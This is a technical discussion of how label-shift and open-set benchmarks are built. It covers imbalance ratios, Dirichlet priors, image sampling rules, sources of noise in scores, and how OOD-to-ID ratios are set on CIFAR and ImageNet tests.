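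By the same rule, a forward test involves no shift only if its R matches that of the training set, so it isn't always mild. For a CIFAR-100 training set with R = 2, a forward test at R = 50 has weights that differ by a factor of 25. Its do-nothing error was 0.60, compared with 0.05 for a balanced test. Uncorrected accuracy was still higher on the forward test (70.7%) than on the balanced test (68.0%), because the extra images came from classes that the network recognised slightly better.

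When the class order is shuffled at random, each class's share of the test set averages 1/K over many shuffles, so the average accuracy equals the accuracy on a balanced test for any R. In the long-tailed case, the shuffled averages were between 41.0% and 42.1% for every R from 2 to 50. With the steadily falling recalls described above, accuracy at R = 50 would have a standard deviation of about 3 points across shuffles. The forward and backward accuracies are more than eight standard deviations from the average, so a random order would almost never come near them.

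If recall is lower for classes with fewer training examples, forward order gives the best-case accuracy and backward order the worst-case accuracy among all arrangements of the same test class sizes. The average of the two accuracies doesn't tell us how well the classifier would do on a typical long-tailed test set.

### With a balanced source, the order has no special meaning

When all the training classes are the same size, they have no size ranking for the test set to follow or reverse. "Forward" then usually follows the dataset's numbering of the classes, and "backward" reverses it. Both orders use the same set of weights, so the do-nothing error is the same.

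Some open-set experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) report forward and backward results separately. Their classifiers were trained on the standard, balanced training sets, so neither direction involves a larger shift, though readers who know these labels from long-tailed recognition might expect the backward test to be harder. On CIFAR-100, the do-nothing error in both orders was 0.426 at R = 10, 1.101 at R = 50 and 1.405 at R = 100.

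Results can still differ between the two orders because some classes are easier to recognise than others. In the same experiments, with R = 100 and one OOD image for every hundred ID images, BBSE had an error of 0.010 forward and 0.002 backward on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the backward error was larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.17 forward. With a balanced source, forward and backward are best read as two arbitrary choices of which classes to make common. Testing a few more shuffled class orders would give a better estimate of how much the choice matters.

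The difference between forward and backward test sets depends on how balanced the source is. Most papers treat ImageNet's standard training set as balanced, though it has between 732 and 1,300 images per class. In the tests of MAPLS, the do-nothing error at R = 50 was 1.08 forward but 1.55 backward. Most classes have the full 1,300 images, but the backward test makes the few smaller classes the most frequent, and their small source share inflates weights that are already large. Uncorrected accuracy was also lower, at 72.3% backward compared with 78.2% forward. An imbalance this mild probably can't explain the whole drop, so the classes at the end of the list may also be harder to recognise.

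### How severe is a given imbalance ratio?

For a balanced source, the severity follows from the shape of the curve. Let u be a class's position in the ranking, from 0 for the largest class to 1 for the smallest. Its weight is then proportional to R^(−u). With many classes, we can replace sums by integrals:

- the mean of R^(−u) is (1 − 1/R) / ln R
- the mean of its square is (1 − 1/R²) / (2 ln R)

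The weights must average 1, so we divide the second by the square of the first to get the mean squared weight. Subtracting 1 gives

do-nothing error ≈ (ln R / 2) · (R + 1)/(R − 1) − 1

The error rises slowly because it grows with the logarithm of R. Doubling R from 50 to 100 raises the error from 1.04 to 1.35, which makes the test about 30% more severe.

The formula gives 0.41, 1.04 and 1.35 for R = 10, 50 and 100, slightly less than the values of 0.426, 1.101 and 1.405 reported for CIFAR-100. Part of the gap arises because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of infinitely many. The exact sum for K classes is

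K · (1 − q)(1 + q^K) / ((1 + q)(1 − q^K)) − 1, with q = R^(−1/(K−1))

For a hundred classes this is 0.415, 1.053 and 1.370.

Rounding explains most of the rest. The largest class in a CIFAR-100 test set has at most 100 images, and at R = 50 the average class has about 25. Rounding down removes about half an image from each class, which lowers the average size by 2% but leaves the differences between classes nearly unchanged, so the relative unevenness rises. The error becomes about 1.095, close to the 1.094 in the tests of MAPLS and the 1.101 in the open-set experiments. The same correction gives 0.425 at R = 10. At R = 100 it gives 1.43, which is slightly too high. The smallest classes there have one or two images, so the result is sensitive to how the software handles them.

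With ten classes, the many-class formula is less accurate. It gives 1.35 for R = 100, while the exact sum gives 1.53 and the whole-number counts in the CIFAR-10 table above give 1.54. The value reported for CIFAR-10 in the open-set experiments is also 1.54.

Calculating the severity can also expose mistakes in a table. In the CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS with balanced training, the do-nothing error listed under R = 25 is 0.78 for ordered test sets but 0.69 for shuffled ones. Shuffling can't change this number when the source is balanced. A ratio of 20 would give about 0.69, so the shuffled test sets probably had R = 20.

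### Putting α and R on one scale

Papers often report Dirichlet and long-tailed results side by side without saying which shift is larger. With a balanced source and many classes, the expected do-nothing error of a Dirichlet draw is about 1/α, so we can match each R with the α that gives the same do-nothing error.

| R | Do-nothing error, many classes | Reported for CIFAR-100 | α of equal expected severity |
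|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.215 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.426 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.780 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.09–1.10 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.405 | 0.74 |

A Dirichlet shift with α = 10 is about as severe as a long-tailed shift with R = 3, and α = 1 is about as severe as R = 45. The two Dirichlet settings that Ye and colleagues used are therefore close to the ends of their long-tailed range, which runs from R = 2 to R = 50. Their long-tailed tests add shifts of intermediate severity, but with a balanced source they add hardly any that are more severe than α = 1.

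Very small values of α have no practical long-tailed equivalent. With many classes, matching α = 0.1 would take an R of more than three billion. Even on CIFAR-10, where α = 0.1 has an expected error of only 4.5, R would have to be about 70,000, but the largest class has only 1,000 test images.

The α that matches a given R also depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, R = 100 is about as severe as α = 0.48, compared with α = 0.74 when there are many classes.

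Two test sets with the same do-nothing error can still differ in shape. With a hundred classes, the largest class in a long-tailed test set with R = 45 is 3.9 times the average size, and 5% of the classes have less than a tenth of the average. In a typical Dirichlet draw at α = 1, the largest class is 5.2 times the average, and about 9% of the classes fall below a tenth of it. The Dirichlet test set is more extreme at both ends and can leave out some classes entirely, whereas a long-tailed test set keeps every class as long as n_max is at least R.

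If the source is balanced, the severity of a long-tailed test is the same in every run, even when the class order is shuffled. The severity of Dirichlet draws varies a lot, especially with few classes. Shuffled long-tailed sets therefore give more control when comparing two methods at a known severity, while Dirichlet draws cover a wider variety of priors.

All of these matches assume a balanced source. With a long-tailed source, the order matters far more than R does. For the long-tailed CIFAR-100 classifier above, Dirichlet draws at α = 1 were far more severe than the forward test at R = 50 and far less severe than the backward one, so no single α matches both orders.

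### Can a method exploit a fixed order?

Estimating a prior over 100 classes generally means estimating 99 separate numbers. If a method assumes that the test set follows the exponential curve in forward or backward order, it needs to estimate only one number, the imbalance ratio, with a sign to show the direction.

That number is easy to estimate. Divide the classes into the half that was larger in training and the half that was smaller, and let h be the share of test images that belong to the first half. With many classes,

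R = (h / (1 − h))²

The value of h is 87.6% for a forward test with R = 50, 50% for a balanced test, and 12.4% for a backward test with R = 50. If a method knew the ranking but misjudged h as 85% on the forward test, it would infer R = 32 and fill in all the class shares from the curve. With a balanced source, its error would be about 0.011, or 1% of the do-nothing error. In the CIFAR-100 tests, MLLS, which assumes nothing about the order, had an error of 0.052 on the forward test at R = 50. A method with a rough estimate of h and the right assumption could have a much lower error than MLLS without being any better at telling individual classes apart.

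None of the published methods in the tests discussed here uses exactly this shortcut, but some are built around the same family of priors. LSC, by Wei and colleagues, trains a small neural network to estimate the test prior. They repeatedly resample the training set with a chosen prior, average the classifier's scores over each sample, and train the network to predict the prior from those averages. They choose the priors' imbalance ratios from the range 1/100 to 100, where a ratio below 1 presumably means backward order. If the test sets are ordered too, the network is tested on nearly the same kind of priors it was trained on.

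LSC has a second step that depends on the order. Methods for long-tailed training tend to give rare classes scores that are too high, so LSC sets the lowest scores for each image to zero before estimating the prior. To decide how many, it compares the estimated total share of the head classes, those that are common in training, with that of the tail classes. If one total is more than 1.5 times the other, LSC chooses the number that favours the larger group. Otherwise, it treats the test set as uniform. This works for forward, balanced and backward tests, but a shuffled test set can be very uneven and still have similar head and tail totals, in which case LSC would treat it as uniform at this step.

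This doesn't prove that LSC's gains come from the fixed order. Wei and colleagues present the estimation framework as general, with the user free to choose other priors for the simulation, and their theoretical error bounds assume that all priors are equally likely, as in a Dirichlet draw with α = 1. But good results on ordered test sets alone don't show whether LSC can estimate arbitrary priors or only recognise whether the tail runs forward or backward.

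A similar concern applies to SADE, because its experts cover long-tailed, uniform and inversely long-tailed cases, which are close to the forward, balanced and backward tests. DirMixE varies its priors, which makes a method less dependent on the exact class shares, but the profiles around which the priors vary may still follow the training order.

Shuffling the class order removes the advantage. The sorted class sizes may still follow a known curve, but the method must estimate which class has which size. If it assumed forward order, the assumed order would be unrelated to the true one, and with a balanced source the expected error would be twice the error of making no correction, or about 2.1 for R = 50.

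BBSE and MLLS don't distinguish head classes from tail classes. Renumbering the classes would only renumber their estimates, so they can't exploit the class order. Ordered test sets are therefore a problem mainly when comparing such methods with ones designed for long-tailed recognition. The forward and backward sets are still useful there as the two extremes, but a fair test also needs shuffled sets with the same R. If a method leads on the forward and backward sets but loses its lead after shuffling, the lead probably came from knowing the order.

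## How are the images drawn, and how much of a score is sampling noise?

Once the prior is chosen, somebody still has to pick the images, and a benchmark has a limited number of them in each class. If class i has nᵢ images and no image may appear twice, the largest possible test set with prior π has

N_max = minᵢ (nᵢ/πᵢ)

images. When every class has the same number of images, the class with the largest share runs out first.

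CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. At α = 1, the largest class has an expected share of about 5.2%, so a test set of 2,500 images needs about 130 images from that class, and a test set of 7,500 needs about 389. Sampling without repeats therefore limits the test set to about 2,000 images in a typical draw.

### Ways round the limit

Researchers can draw with replacement, so the same image may appear several times. They can also cap each class at the number of images it has, shrink the whole test set until the prior fits, or reject priors that don't fit and draw again. The table shows how each choice affects a CIFAR-100 test set at α = 1 that is meant to have 2,500 images.

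| Method | Images in the test set | Expected do-nothing error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with replacement | 2,500 | 0.98 | Repeated images |
| Cap each class at 100 | about 2,460 | 0.88 | The largest classes lose images |
| Shrink the test set | about 2,000 | 0.98 | The size changes with every prior |
| Reject priors that don't fit | 2,500 | just under 0.8 | Only about 12% of draws survive |

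Drawing with replacement keeps both the prior and the size of the test set, but makes the set look more informative than it is. In 389 draws from 100 images, about 98 of the images appear, roughly four times each. The usual standard error of a recall p measured on m images, √(p(1 − p)/m), treats all 389 draws as different images and gives 2.3 percentage points for a recall of 70%. Including the chance variation in which 100 images the benchmark contains raises the uncertainty about the classifier's recall on new images to 5.1 points. Using each image once would give 4.6 points, which is slightly better because no image then counts more than another.

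Capping makes the shift milder, especially in larger test sets. The expected do-nothing error falls to about 0.58 at 5,000 images and 0.42 at 7,500. Three test sets all labelled α = 1 would then differ considerably in severity.

Rejecting priors also removes the most uneven ones and soon becomes impractical. For a test set of 5,000 images, fewer than one draw in a million would fit.

Shrinking the test set preserves the prior and avoids repeated images, but it makes the size of the test set depend on α. Zhang and colleagues, who use this method, first enlarged the test pool by dividing the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 into 20,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. This gives about 3,000 test images per class instead of the standard 1,000. If the largest class has its average share for a given α, the test set can contain at most about 4,500 images at α = 0.1, 10,000 at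 α = 1 and 20,000 at α = 10. The most severe shifts therefore get the smallest test sets, and some of the difference in scores between values of α may come from sample size. The larger test pool also leaves the classifier with 20,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000.

### Which method do the studies use?

Zhang and colleagues report that Alexandari and colleagues draw images with replacement, as Lipton and colleagues do, and that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues draw without replacement. Zhang and colleagues object to replacement because it can pick the same image repeatedly, especially under an extreme shift or when each class has few images. They argue that this makes the results less robust and the test distributions unrealistic.

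The code can be a more reliable guide to how images are drawn than its description. One released script for Dirichlet shift calculates N_max as above and then draws the images without replacement, although a comment above the draw refers to sampling with replacement.

The experimental details of the MAPLS tests give the sizes of the Dirichlet test sets (2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 images on CIFAR-100) but not the rule for a class that runs out of images. If such classes had been capped at the images available, the do-nothing error at α = 1 would have been about 0.88, 0.58 and 0.42 for the three sizes, but the values in the tables are 0.99, 1.01 and 1.00. Unless the tables use the intended class shares instead of the actual ones, these values rule out capping, and the most likely explanation is that images were repeated.

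The errors of MLLS in the same tests are weak evidence for the same conclusion. At α = 10, where few classes run out, they fell as the test set grew, from 0.045 to 0.029 to 0.024. At α = 1 they fell from 0.044 to 0.031, then rose to 0.033, as one would expect if many of the last 2,500 images were copies. Ye and colleagues published their code, so anyone rebuilding the tests can check whether images were copied. The ID test sets in the open-set experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 also came from that code.

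*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* fixes its Dirichlet test sets on CIFAR-100 at 3,000 images. At α = 1 the largest class needs about 156 images, but each class has only 100 test images, and the paper doesn't explain where the extra ones come from. Its formula for the class counts, which multiplies the Dirichlet shares by the test "class sizes" and rounds down, is also ambiguous. If "class sizes" means the 100 images per class, the whole test set would have fewer than 100 images, so the term presumably means the total of 3,000.

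### Fixed counts or random labels?

For a test set of size N, the researcher can either fix the count of each class at N·πⱼ, rounded to a whole number, or draw N labels at random according to π and then pick an image for each label. With random draws, the actual class shares vary around π.

With random labels, the actual share of class j has a variance of πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)/N. For a balanced source, we multiply by K² to turn shares into weights and average over the classes, which gives

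extra do-nothing error = (K/N)·(1 − Σⱼ πⱼ²)

or roughly K/N. With 1,000 classes and 12,500 images this is 0.08. That hardly matters at α = 1, where the expected do-nothing error is about 1, but at α = 10 it raises the error from 0.10 to 0.18. A shift meant to be mild becomes nearly twice as severe.

The published errors in the CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS at α = 10 fit fixed counts much better than random labels. Random labels would have given do-nothing errors of about 0.139, 0.119 and 0.112 for the three sizes, but the published errors are 0.104, 0.102 and 0.101.

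When labels are drawn at random, the researcher must also choose whether to score the estimates against the intended π or the shares actually drawn. If she uses π, even a method that could see every test label would have an error of about K/N. Using the drawn shares removes that error.

Alexandari and colleagues ran an MNIST test in which they cut one digit to 1% of the target. If they had measured error against the intended shares, sampling noise alone would have kept it at about 0.0011 or higher with 8,000 images. Calibrated MLLS had a median error of 0.00052, less than half that, so they must have used the actual shares or fixed the counts. Two papers that measure error against different shares can report very different errors for the same estimates.

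### What rounding does to the smallest classes

Rounding down hardly changes a class of 100 images, but a class that is due less than one image disappears.

The open-set experiments divide the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 into sets of 9,000 and 1,000, so the larger set has 90 images per class. A long-tailed curve with R = 100 assigns 0.99, 0.94 and 0.9 of an image to the last three classes. Rounding down would leave all three empty, so the test would cover only 97 classes and its nominal imbalance ratio would no longer describe it. Rounding to the nearest whole number, or giving every class at least one image, would keep all 100 classes.

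Dirichlet draws can leave classes empty in the same way. At α = 1, a CIFAR-100 test set of 2,500 images has about four empty classes on average. With 1,000 classes and 12,500 images, about 77 classes are empty, and the test set is about 500 images short of its intended size.

Small differences in the formula for the curve also change the ratio slightly. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* uses the exponent i/K where the usual curve has (i − 1)/(K − 1). With a hundred classes, this reduces a nominal ratio of 50 to 48 before rounding.

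### Where the variation in a score comes from

Rerunning the same test can give a different score because the prior or the images have changed, or because the classifier has been retrained.

The effect of the prior depends on how much the classes differ in difficulty. If s is the standard deviation of the recalls across classes, then the accuracy of an uncorrected classifier varies over symmetric Dirichlet draws with a standard deviation of

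s / √(Kα + 1)

Suppose s is 15 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Accuracy then varies by about 1.5 points from prior to prior at α = 1, and by about 0.5 points at α = 10. The choice of images adds a standard error of about 0.9 points, given 2,500 images and an accuracy of 70%. The prior therefore adds more noise than the images at α = 1 and less at α = 10.

Averaging over 50 test sets, each with a newly drawn prior and newly drawn images, reduces the noise from both by a factor of about seven. But all 50 sets are drawn from the same 10,000 test images, so redrawing does not reduce the uncertainty of roughly half a point about accuracy on images outside that pool.

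The CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS show how much noise can remain after averaging over 50 shuffled test sets. When the class order is random, an uncorrected classifier has the same expected accuracy for every R. Yet with balanced training, its average accuracy was 70.13% at R = 50 and 70.97% in the next setting. A difference of about that size, 0.84 points, between two settings in these tables may well be noise.

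Differences between methods are more trustworthy if every method gets the same test sets, because an easy prior or a lucky choice of images then helps them all. Papers should report whether the methods shared test sets and give the standard error of the difference itself.

Variation between trained networks is harder to average out. With most increases in training-set imbalance, uncorrected accuracy on the balanced CIFAR-100 test set fell by 5 to 8 points. Between training ratios of 50 and 100, it fell by less than 1 point, from 42.65% to 41.76%. After correction with MAPLS, the network trained at a ratio of 100 was more accurate than the one trained at 50 (48.57% against 46.98%), although it had learned from 10,800 images instead of 12,600. Its uncorrected accuracy was also almost 4 points higher on the forward test at R = 50.

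One of these networks may have turned out unusually good, or the other unusually bad, by chance. Retraining both a few times would show whether that happened, but adding more test sets would not, because the same two trained networks would be used on all of them.

The held-back source images also add noise, since they determine the calibration and the confusion matrix. The choice of this validation set can affect the error more than the choice of method does. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Zhang and colleagues at α = 1, MLLS with class-by-class recalibration had an error of 0.0045 with 1,000 validation images and 0.0011 with 2,500.

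### How many repeats do studies run?

On CIFAR-100, each average in the MAPLS tests covers 20 test sets if the classes are in forward or backward order, and 50 if the order is shuffled or the prior comes from a Dirichlet distribution. Forward and backward order each have a fixed prior, so the 20 repeats can only average out variation from the choice of images. Alexandari and colleagues spread their 100 trials over ten networks, which also averages out some of the variation from training.

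The open-set experiments use three networks trained with different random seeds. In the plots of the estimated ID share, the shaded bands show one standard deviation over the networks and the OOD datasets together. A wide band could therefore mean that the estimate varies between networks, or only that some OOD datasets are harder than others.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* averages 100 trials, but its tables have no error bars. In one CIFAR-100 setting (a training ratio of 5 and α = 2.5), the tables mark FMAPLS as the most accurate method at 65.99%, with two older methods at 65.96%. That lead is about one image in a test set of 3,000.

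Suppose that all methods had the same test sets and that two of them differed in correctness on 1% of the images. Their average difference over 100 trials would have a standard error of about 0.02 points, so a lead of 0.03 would be weak evidence. If each method had separate test sets, a lead that small would be no evidence.

More repeats don't help much when a few runs go badly wrong. In the MAPLS tests with a training ratio of 50, the average error of BBSE with hard predictions was 91 on one ordered test set and 450 million on another. If BBSE's confusion matrix is nearly singular, a single run can produce an error large enough to dominate the average of all 20. Reporting the median and the share of failed runs would show how BBSE usually performs and how often it fails.

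Odd results in a table can come from reporting errors rather than sampling noise. In the shuffled tests with a training ratio of 10, MLLS with full scores has listed accuracies of 50.66%, 49.36%, 47.83%, 46.69% and 45.80%. The same five numbers appear in the same row for a training ratio of 100. They are well below the uncorrected accuracies of 54% to 55%, while MLLS with hard predictions exceeds those uncorrected accuracies. Somebody probably copied the row into the wrong place.

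### A tail class with five images

Overall accuracy depends mostly on the large classes, so the noise is worst in scores for individual small classes. Take a class with five test images and a true recall of 70%. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. The measured recall can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If the classifier gets three of the five right, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%, so the test says almost nothing about this class.

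Repeating the draw reduces the standard error, but not below 4.6 points, the error from using all 100 available images once. With 20 test sets, each containing a new choice of five of those images, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

Classes this small are common in long-tailed tests. On CIFAR-100 with R = 50, 28 of the 100 classes have five test images or fewer. They make up less than 4% of the test set, so they barely affect overall accuracy, but they carry 28% of the weight in an average of recalls over classes. If each has a true recall of 70%, sampling noise in these classes alone gives that average a standard error of about 1.5 points on a single test set. For class-averaged recall, it is better to measure each class on all of its test images, since under label shift the recall of an uncorrected classifier doesn't depend on π. After correction, recall does depend on the estimated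 prior, so the researcher would have to apply the estimate from the small test set to the full pool.

### What a paper has to state

To let others rebuild its ID test sets and interpret the scores, a paper should give:

- the pool, including any new split of the benchmark and the number of images left in each class
- the value of α or R, the exact formula for a long-tailed curve, and the class order
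- the intended and actual size of the test set, and the rule for a class that runs out of images
- whether images can repeat, whether the class counts are fixed or random, and how the code rounds them
- whether the error uses the intended or the actual class shares
- the number of priors, image draws and trained networks, and which of these the error bars cover
- whether all methods had the same test sets
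- the source images used for calibration and the confusion matrix

The last item matters because the MAPLS tests estimate the confusion matrix from training images. ImageNet's matrix has a million entries, too many to estimate well from 50,000 validation images, so the tests use about 1.28 million training images. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on, so the matrix may understate the network's errors on new images.

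A paper should also state how it turns an estimated prior into weights. Zhang and colleagues followed earlier work and divided the estimated prior by the average classifier score on the validation images. When they divided by the actual class shares in the validation set instead, MLLS and their own method improved enough to overtake RLLS on uncalibrated classifiers, even though the test images and trained networks were the same.

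Random seeds help others reproduce the test sets, but a seed may give different draws in another version of the software. A list of the image numbers in each test set is safer. For 50 test sets of 2,500 images, the list has 125,000 numbers and fits in a file of less than one megabyte.

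## How is OOD data sub-sampled to fix the OOD-to-ID ratio?

The test sets described so far contain only classes that the classifier knows. An open-set test also needs images from other classes, and the researcher has to decide how many to include. The OOD-to-ID ratio, r, is the number of OOD images divided by the number of ID images. If the animal shelter's test set has 400 photos of cats, dogs and rabbits, adding 40 photos of hedgehogs and tortoises gives r = 0.1.

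The ID share of the mixed test set is 1/(1 + r), which is 400/440 or 90.9% for the shelter. The OOD share is r/(1 + r), or 9.1%, so a ratio of 0.1 gives slightly less than 10% OOD images. An OOD share of s requires r = s/(1 − s), which is 0.111 for a share of 10%.

### What the ratio is if nobody chooses it

OOD images usually come from other public datasets, whose sizes weren't chosen with this test in mind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark for OOD detection, the task of telling OOD images from ID ones. The benchmark sets aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images for tuning and uses the other 9,000 for testing, plus images from six OOD datasets. This table shows what the ratio would be if each dataset were added whole, using the pool sizes from the open-set experiments discussed below.

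| OOD dataset | Content | Images | r against 9,000 ID images | ID share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 70,000 | 7.8 | 11% |
| Places | scenes | 35,195 | 3.9 | 20% |
| SVHN | house numbers | 26,032 | 2.9 | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | objects and animals | 9,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | objects and animals | 7,793 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | 5,640 | 0.63 | 61% |

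The ratio varies by a factor of twelve only because MNIST is a large dataset and Textures is a small one. It also depends on the number of ID test images. For the thousand-class ImageNet benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues use 45,000 ID test images, so SSB-hard, an OOD dataset of 49,000 images, gives r = 1.09. ImageNet-200 has the same OOD datasets but only 9,000 ID test images, which raises the ratio for SSB-hard to 5.4.

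Research on OOD detection can mostly ignore the OOD-to-ID ratio r, because its main metric, AUROC, doesn't depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random OOD image a higher OOD score than a random ID image, so random guessing scores 50%. The benchmark also uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on r. With OOD images as the positives, random guessing scores about 0.89 on MNIST and 0.39 on Textures.

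The ratio r matters for label-shift methods because the OOD share is one of the quantities they estimate. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025), for instance, infers the share of the new class along with those of the known classes. If each OOD dataset were used whole, a method that always guessed "mostly OOD" would do well on MNIST and badly on Textures, and its scores would be a poor measure of how it handles either kind of image.

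### Fixing the ratio

The open-set experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 that came up in earlier sections are those of Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*. Their method combines a classifier for the known classes with a detector that separates ID from OOD images, and estimates the target prior with the OOD class included. Building a test set at a fixed ratio takes four steps:

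1. Resample the ID test images to a Dirichlet or long-tailed prior.
2. Count the ID images that remain, N.
3. Draw r·N images at random from one OOD dataset.
4. Mix the two sets, treat all OOD images as class K+1, and hide the labels.

The number of OOD images has to be calculated after the ID shift, because the shift removes ID images. On CIFAR-10, a long-tailed curve with R = 100 keeps only 2,230 of the 9,000 ID images. Applying r = 0.1 to the original 9,000 would give 900 OOD images, and the actual ratio would be 0.40.

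Known class j makes up πⱼ/(1 + r) of the mixed test set. Every known class's share shrinks by the same factor, so the classes' relative proportions and the do-nothing error over them don't change. Any ID shift can therefore be combined with any OOD-to-ID ratio.

Ye and colleagues used ratios of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which correspond to ID shares of 50%, 90.9% and 99.0%. They crossed these with Dirichlet shifts at α = 1 and α = 10, using 2,500 ID images, and with long-tailed shifts at R = 10, 50 and 100 in forward and backward order. That makes 24 combinations for each CIFAR dataset, or 144 once each is run with all six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10 the image counts, to the nearest image, are:

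| ID shift | ID images | OOD images, r = 1 | OOD images, r = 0.1 | OOD images, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 or 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| Long-tailed, R = 10 | 3,674 | 3,674 | 367 | 37 |
| Long-tailed, R = 50 | 2,516 | 2,516 | 252 | 25 |
| Long-tailed, R = 100 | 2,230 | 2,230 | 223 | 22 |

Even Textures, the smallest OOD pool, has enough images for every cell of the grid, where OOD images are never the majority. At R = 10, Textures could not reach an OOD-to-ID ratio much above 1.5 without repeating images.

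The long-tailed counts assume 900 ID images per class. The list of datasets for these experiments labels the 9,000 CIFAR images "validation" and the other 1,000 "test", but these labels were probably swapped. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the reverse split, and the published do-nothing errors show that the tests used the 9,000 images. With 900 images per class and rounding down, the curve gives errors of 0.487, 1.200 and 1.540 at the three values of R, all matching the published numbers to the last digit. With 100 images per class, the error at R = 100 would be 1.62.

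The do-nothing errors in the long-tailed tests are the same at every ratio. In the Dirichlet tests on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, however, they are 0.98 at r = 1, 0.80 at r = 0.1 and 0.74 at r = 0.01. Adding OOD images can't change these errors, so each ratio must have had its own draws of the ID prior. The long-tailed tests therefore isolate the effect of r better, because comparing ratios in the Dirichlet tests also means comparing different ID shifts.

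The same ratio r also produces a relatively larger OOD class on datasets with more known classes, because the OOD class is r·K times the size of the average known class, where K is the number of known classes. At r = 0.01, the OOD class is a tenth of the average class size on CIFAR-10, equal to it on CIFAR-100 and twice as large on ImageNet-200. At r = 1 on ImageNet-200, it is 200 times as large. For a method that treats "everything else" as just another class, r = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 therefore resembles r = 0.01 on CIFAR-100 more than r = 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

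### What can 22 OOD images represent?

A sample of 22 images can't represent a varied OOD dataset. If the images come from CIFAR-100, they cover about 20 of its 100 classes on average, nearly all of them with a single image. The OOD sample is about as small on ImageNet-200 with R = 100, so it can include at most 2% of SSB-hard's 980 categories. MNIST is less affected because it has only ten digits, and a network trained on photos of animals and vehicles responds to them similarly.

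A detector's success rate measured on 22 images is also imprecise. If the detector catches 70% of OOD images overall, its measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 22 images, 3 points with 223 and 1 point with 2,230.

The ID images cause a bigger problem for estimating the OOD share. Suppose the detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each ID image. Among 2,230 ID images, it would raise about 112 false alarms, five times the number of OOD images in the test set, and that count would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance. Even a researcher who knew both the 5% and the 70% exactly would estimate 22 OOD images from the number of flagged images with a standard error of about 16, so she could hardly tell this test set from one with no OOD images.

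The setting is still useful as a check on the known classes. With so few OOD images, a method's estimates for those classes should be close to its estimates on a closed-set test, and a method that does much worse has a problem that OOD data can't explain. Conclusions about the OOD images need repeated draws. Textures can supply 256 separate samples of 22 images, and each new sample takes little compute because the classifier doesn't need retraining.

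### Holding out classes instead

The OOD images can also come from the same dataset as the ID images if the researcher removes some classes from the training data and lets them appear only in the target. This is common in open-set recognition. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes open-set recognition and OOD detection as the two largest branches of research on detecting distribution shift at test time.

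To build their open-set label shift tests, Garg and colleagues chose the novel classes at random and randomly split the training examples of each remaining class into a source part and a target part. They then merged the novel classes into one, added it to the target, and discarded the target labels. Only three of their seven datasets are the usual image benchmarks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Entity30). The others contain newsgroup posts, gene data from mouse cells (Tabula Muris), photos of skin diseases (DermNet) and microscope images of tumours (BreakHis).

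The novel class's share of the target ranged from 22% on CIFAR-10 to 64% on Tabula Muris, which corresponds to OOD-to-ID ratios of 0.28 to 1.8. The grid of Ye and colleagues has only one ratio in that range, r = 1, so the two sets of experiments mostly use different ratios.

The ratio is harder to choose freely in this construction. Suppose that a dataset has C classes of equal size, that h of them are novel, and that a fraction t of the images in the other classes goes to the target. Then

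r = h / (t·(C − h))

Holding out one class of CIFAR-10 and sending half of the remaining images to the target gives an OOD-to-ID ratio of r = 0.22. Since the fraction sent to the target, t, can't exceed 1, the ratio can't fall below 1/9 unless the researcher sub-samples the novel images. Garg and colleagues varied the novel share within each dataset in additional experiments, and their released code generates new set-ups from a configuration file.

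If each known class is split completely between the source and the target, a class that gives most of its images to the source has few left for the target. For example, if there are 5,000 images each of dogs and cats, and the source gets 4,000 dogs and 2,000 cats, the target gets 1,000 dogs and 3,000 cats. As a side effect, the order of ID class sizes tends to reverse between source and target, somewhat like in a backward long-tailed test.

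### Comparing the two constructions

The main argument for holding out classes is that it removes shortcuts. Two datasets can differ in resolution, compression, colour or framing, and a detector may use those differences instead of the content to tell them apart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues excluded two older OOD datasets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial. Held-out classes come from the same collection as the known ones, so a detector has to rely mainly on what the images show.

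Shortcuts matter most for methods that train on the target images. Garg and colleagues' method trains a network to separate source images from the novel images in the target. If the novel images all came from another dataset, the network could learn to recognise that dataset. Ye and colleagues' method gives its detectors less chance to do this, because they start from a classifier trained on ID images and the method makes its own OOD reference images by blending source images with random noise. But grey digits on a black background are still easy to tell from colour photos, even for a detector that hasn't trained on the digits.

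Mixing datasets can also put known classes into the OOD pool. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed 1,203 images, about one in eight, from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. Without that step, a sample of 22 would contain two or three ID images, and the true OOD-to-ID ratio would be lower than the stated one. Held-out classes avoid this problem if the dataset's labels are correct.

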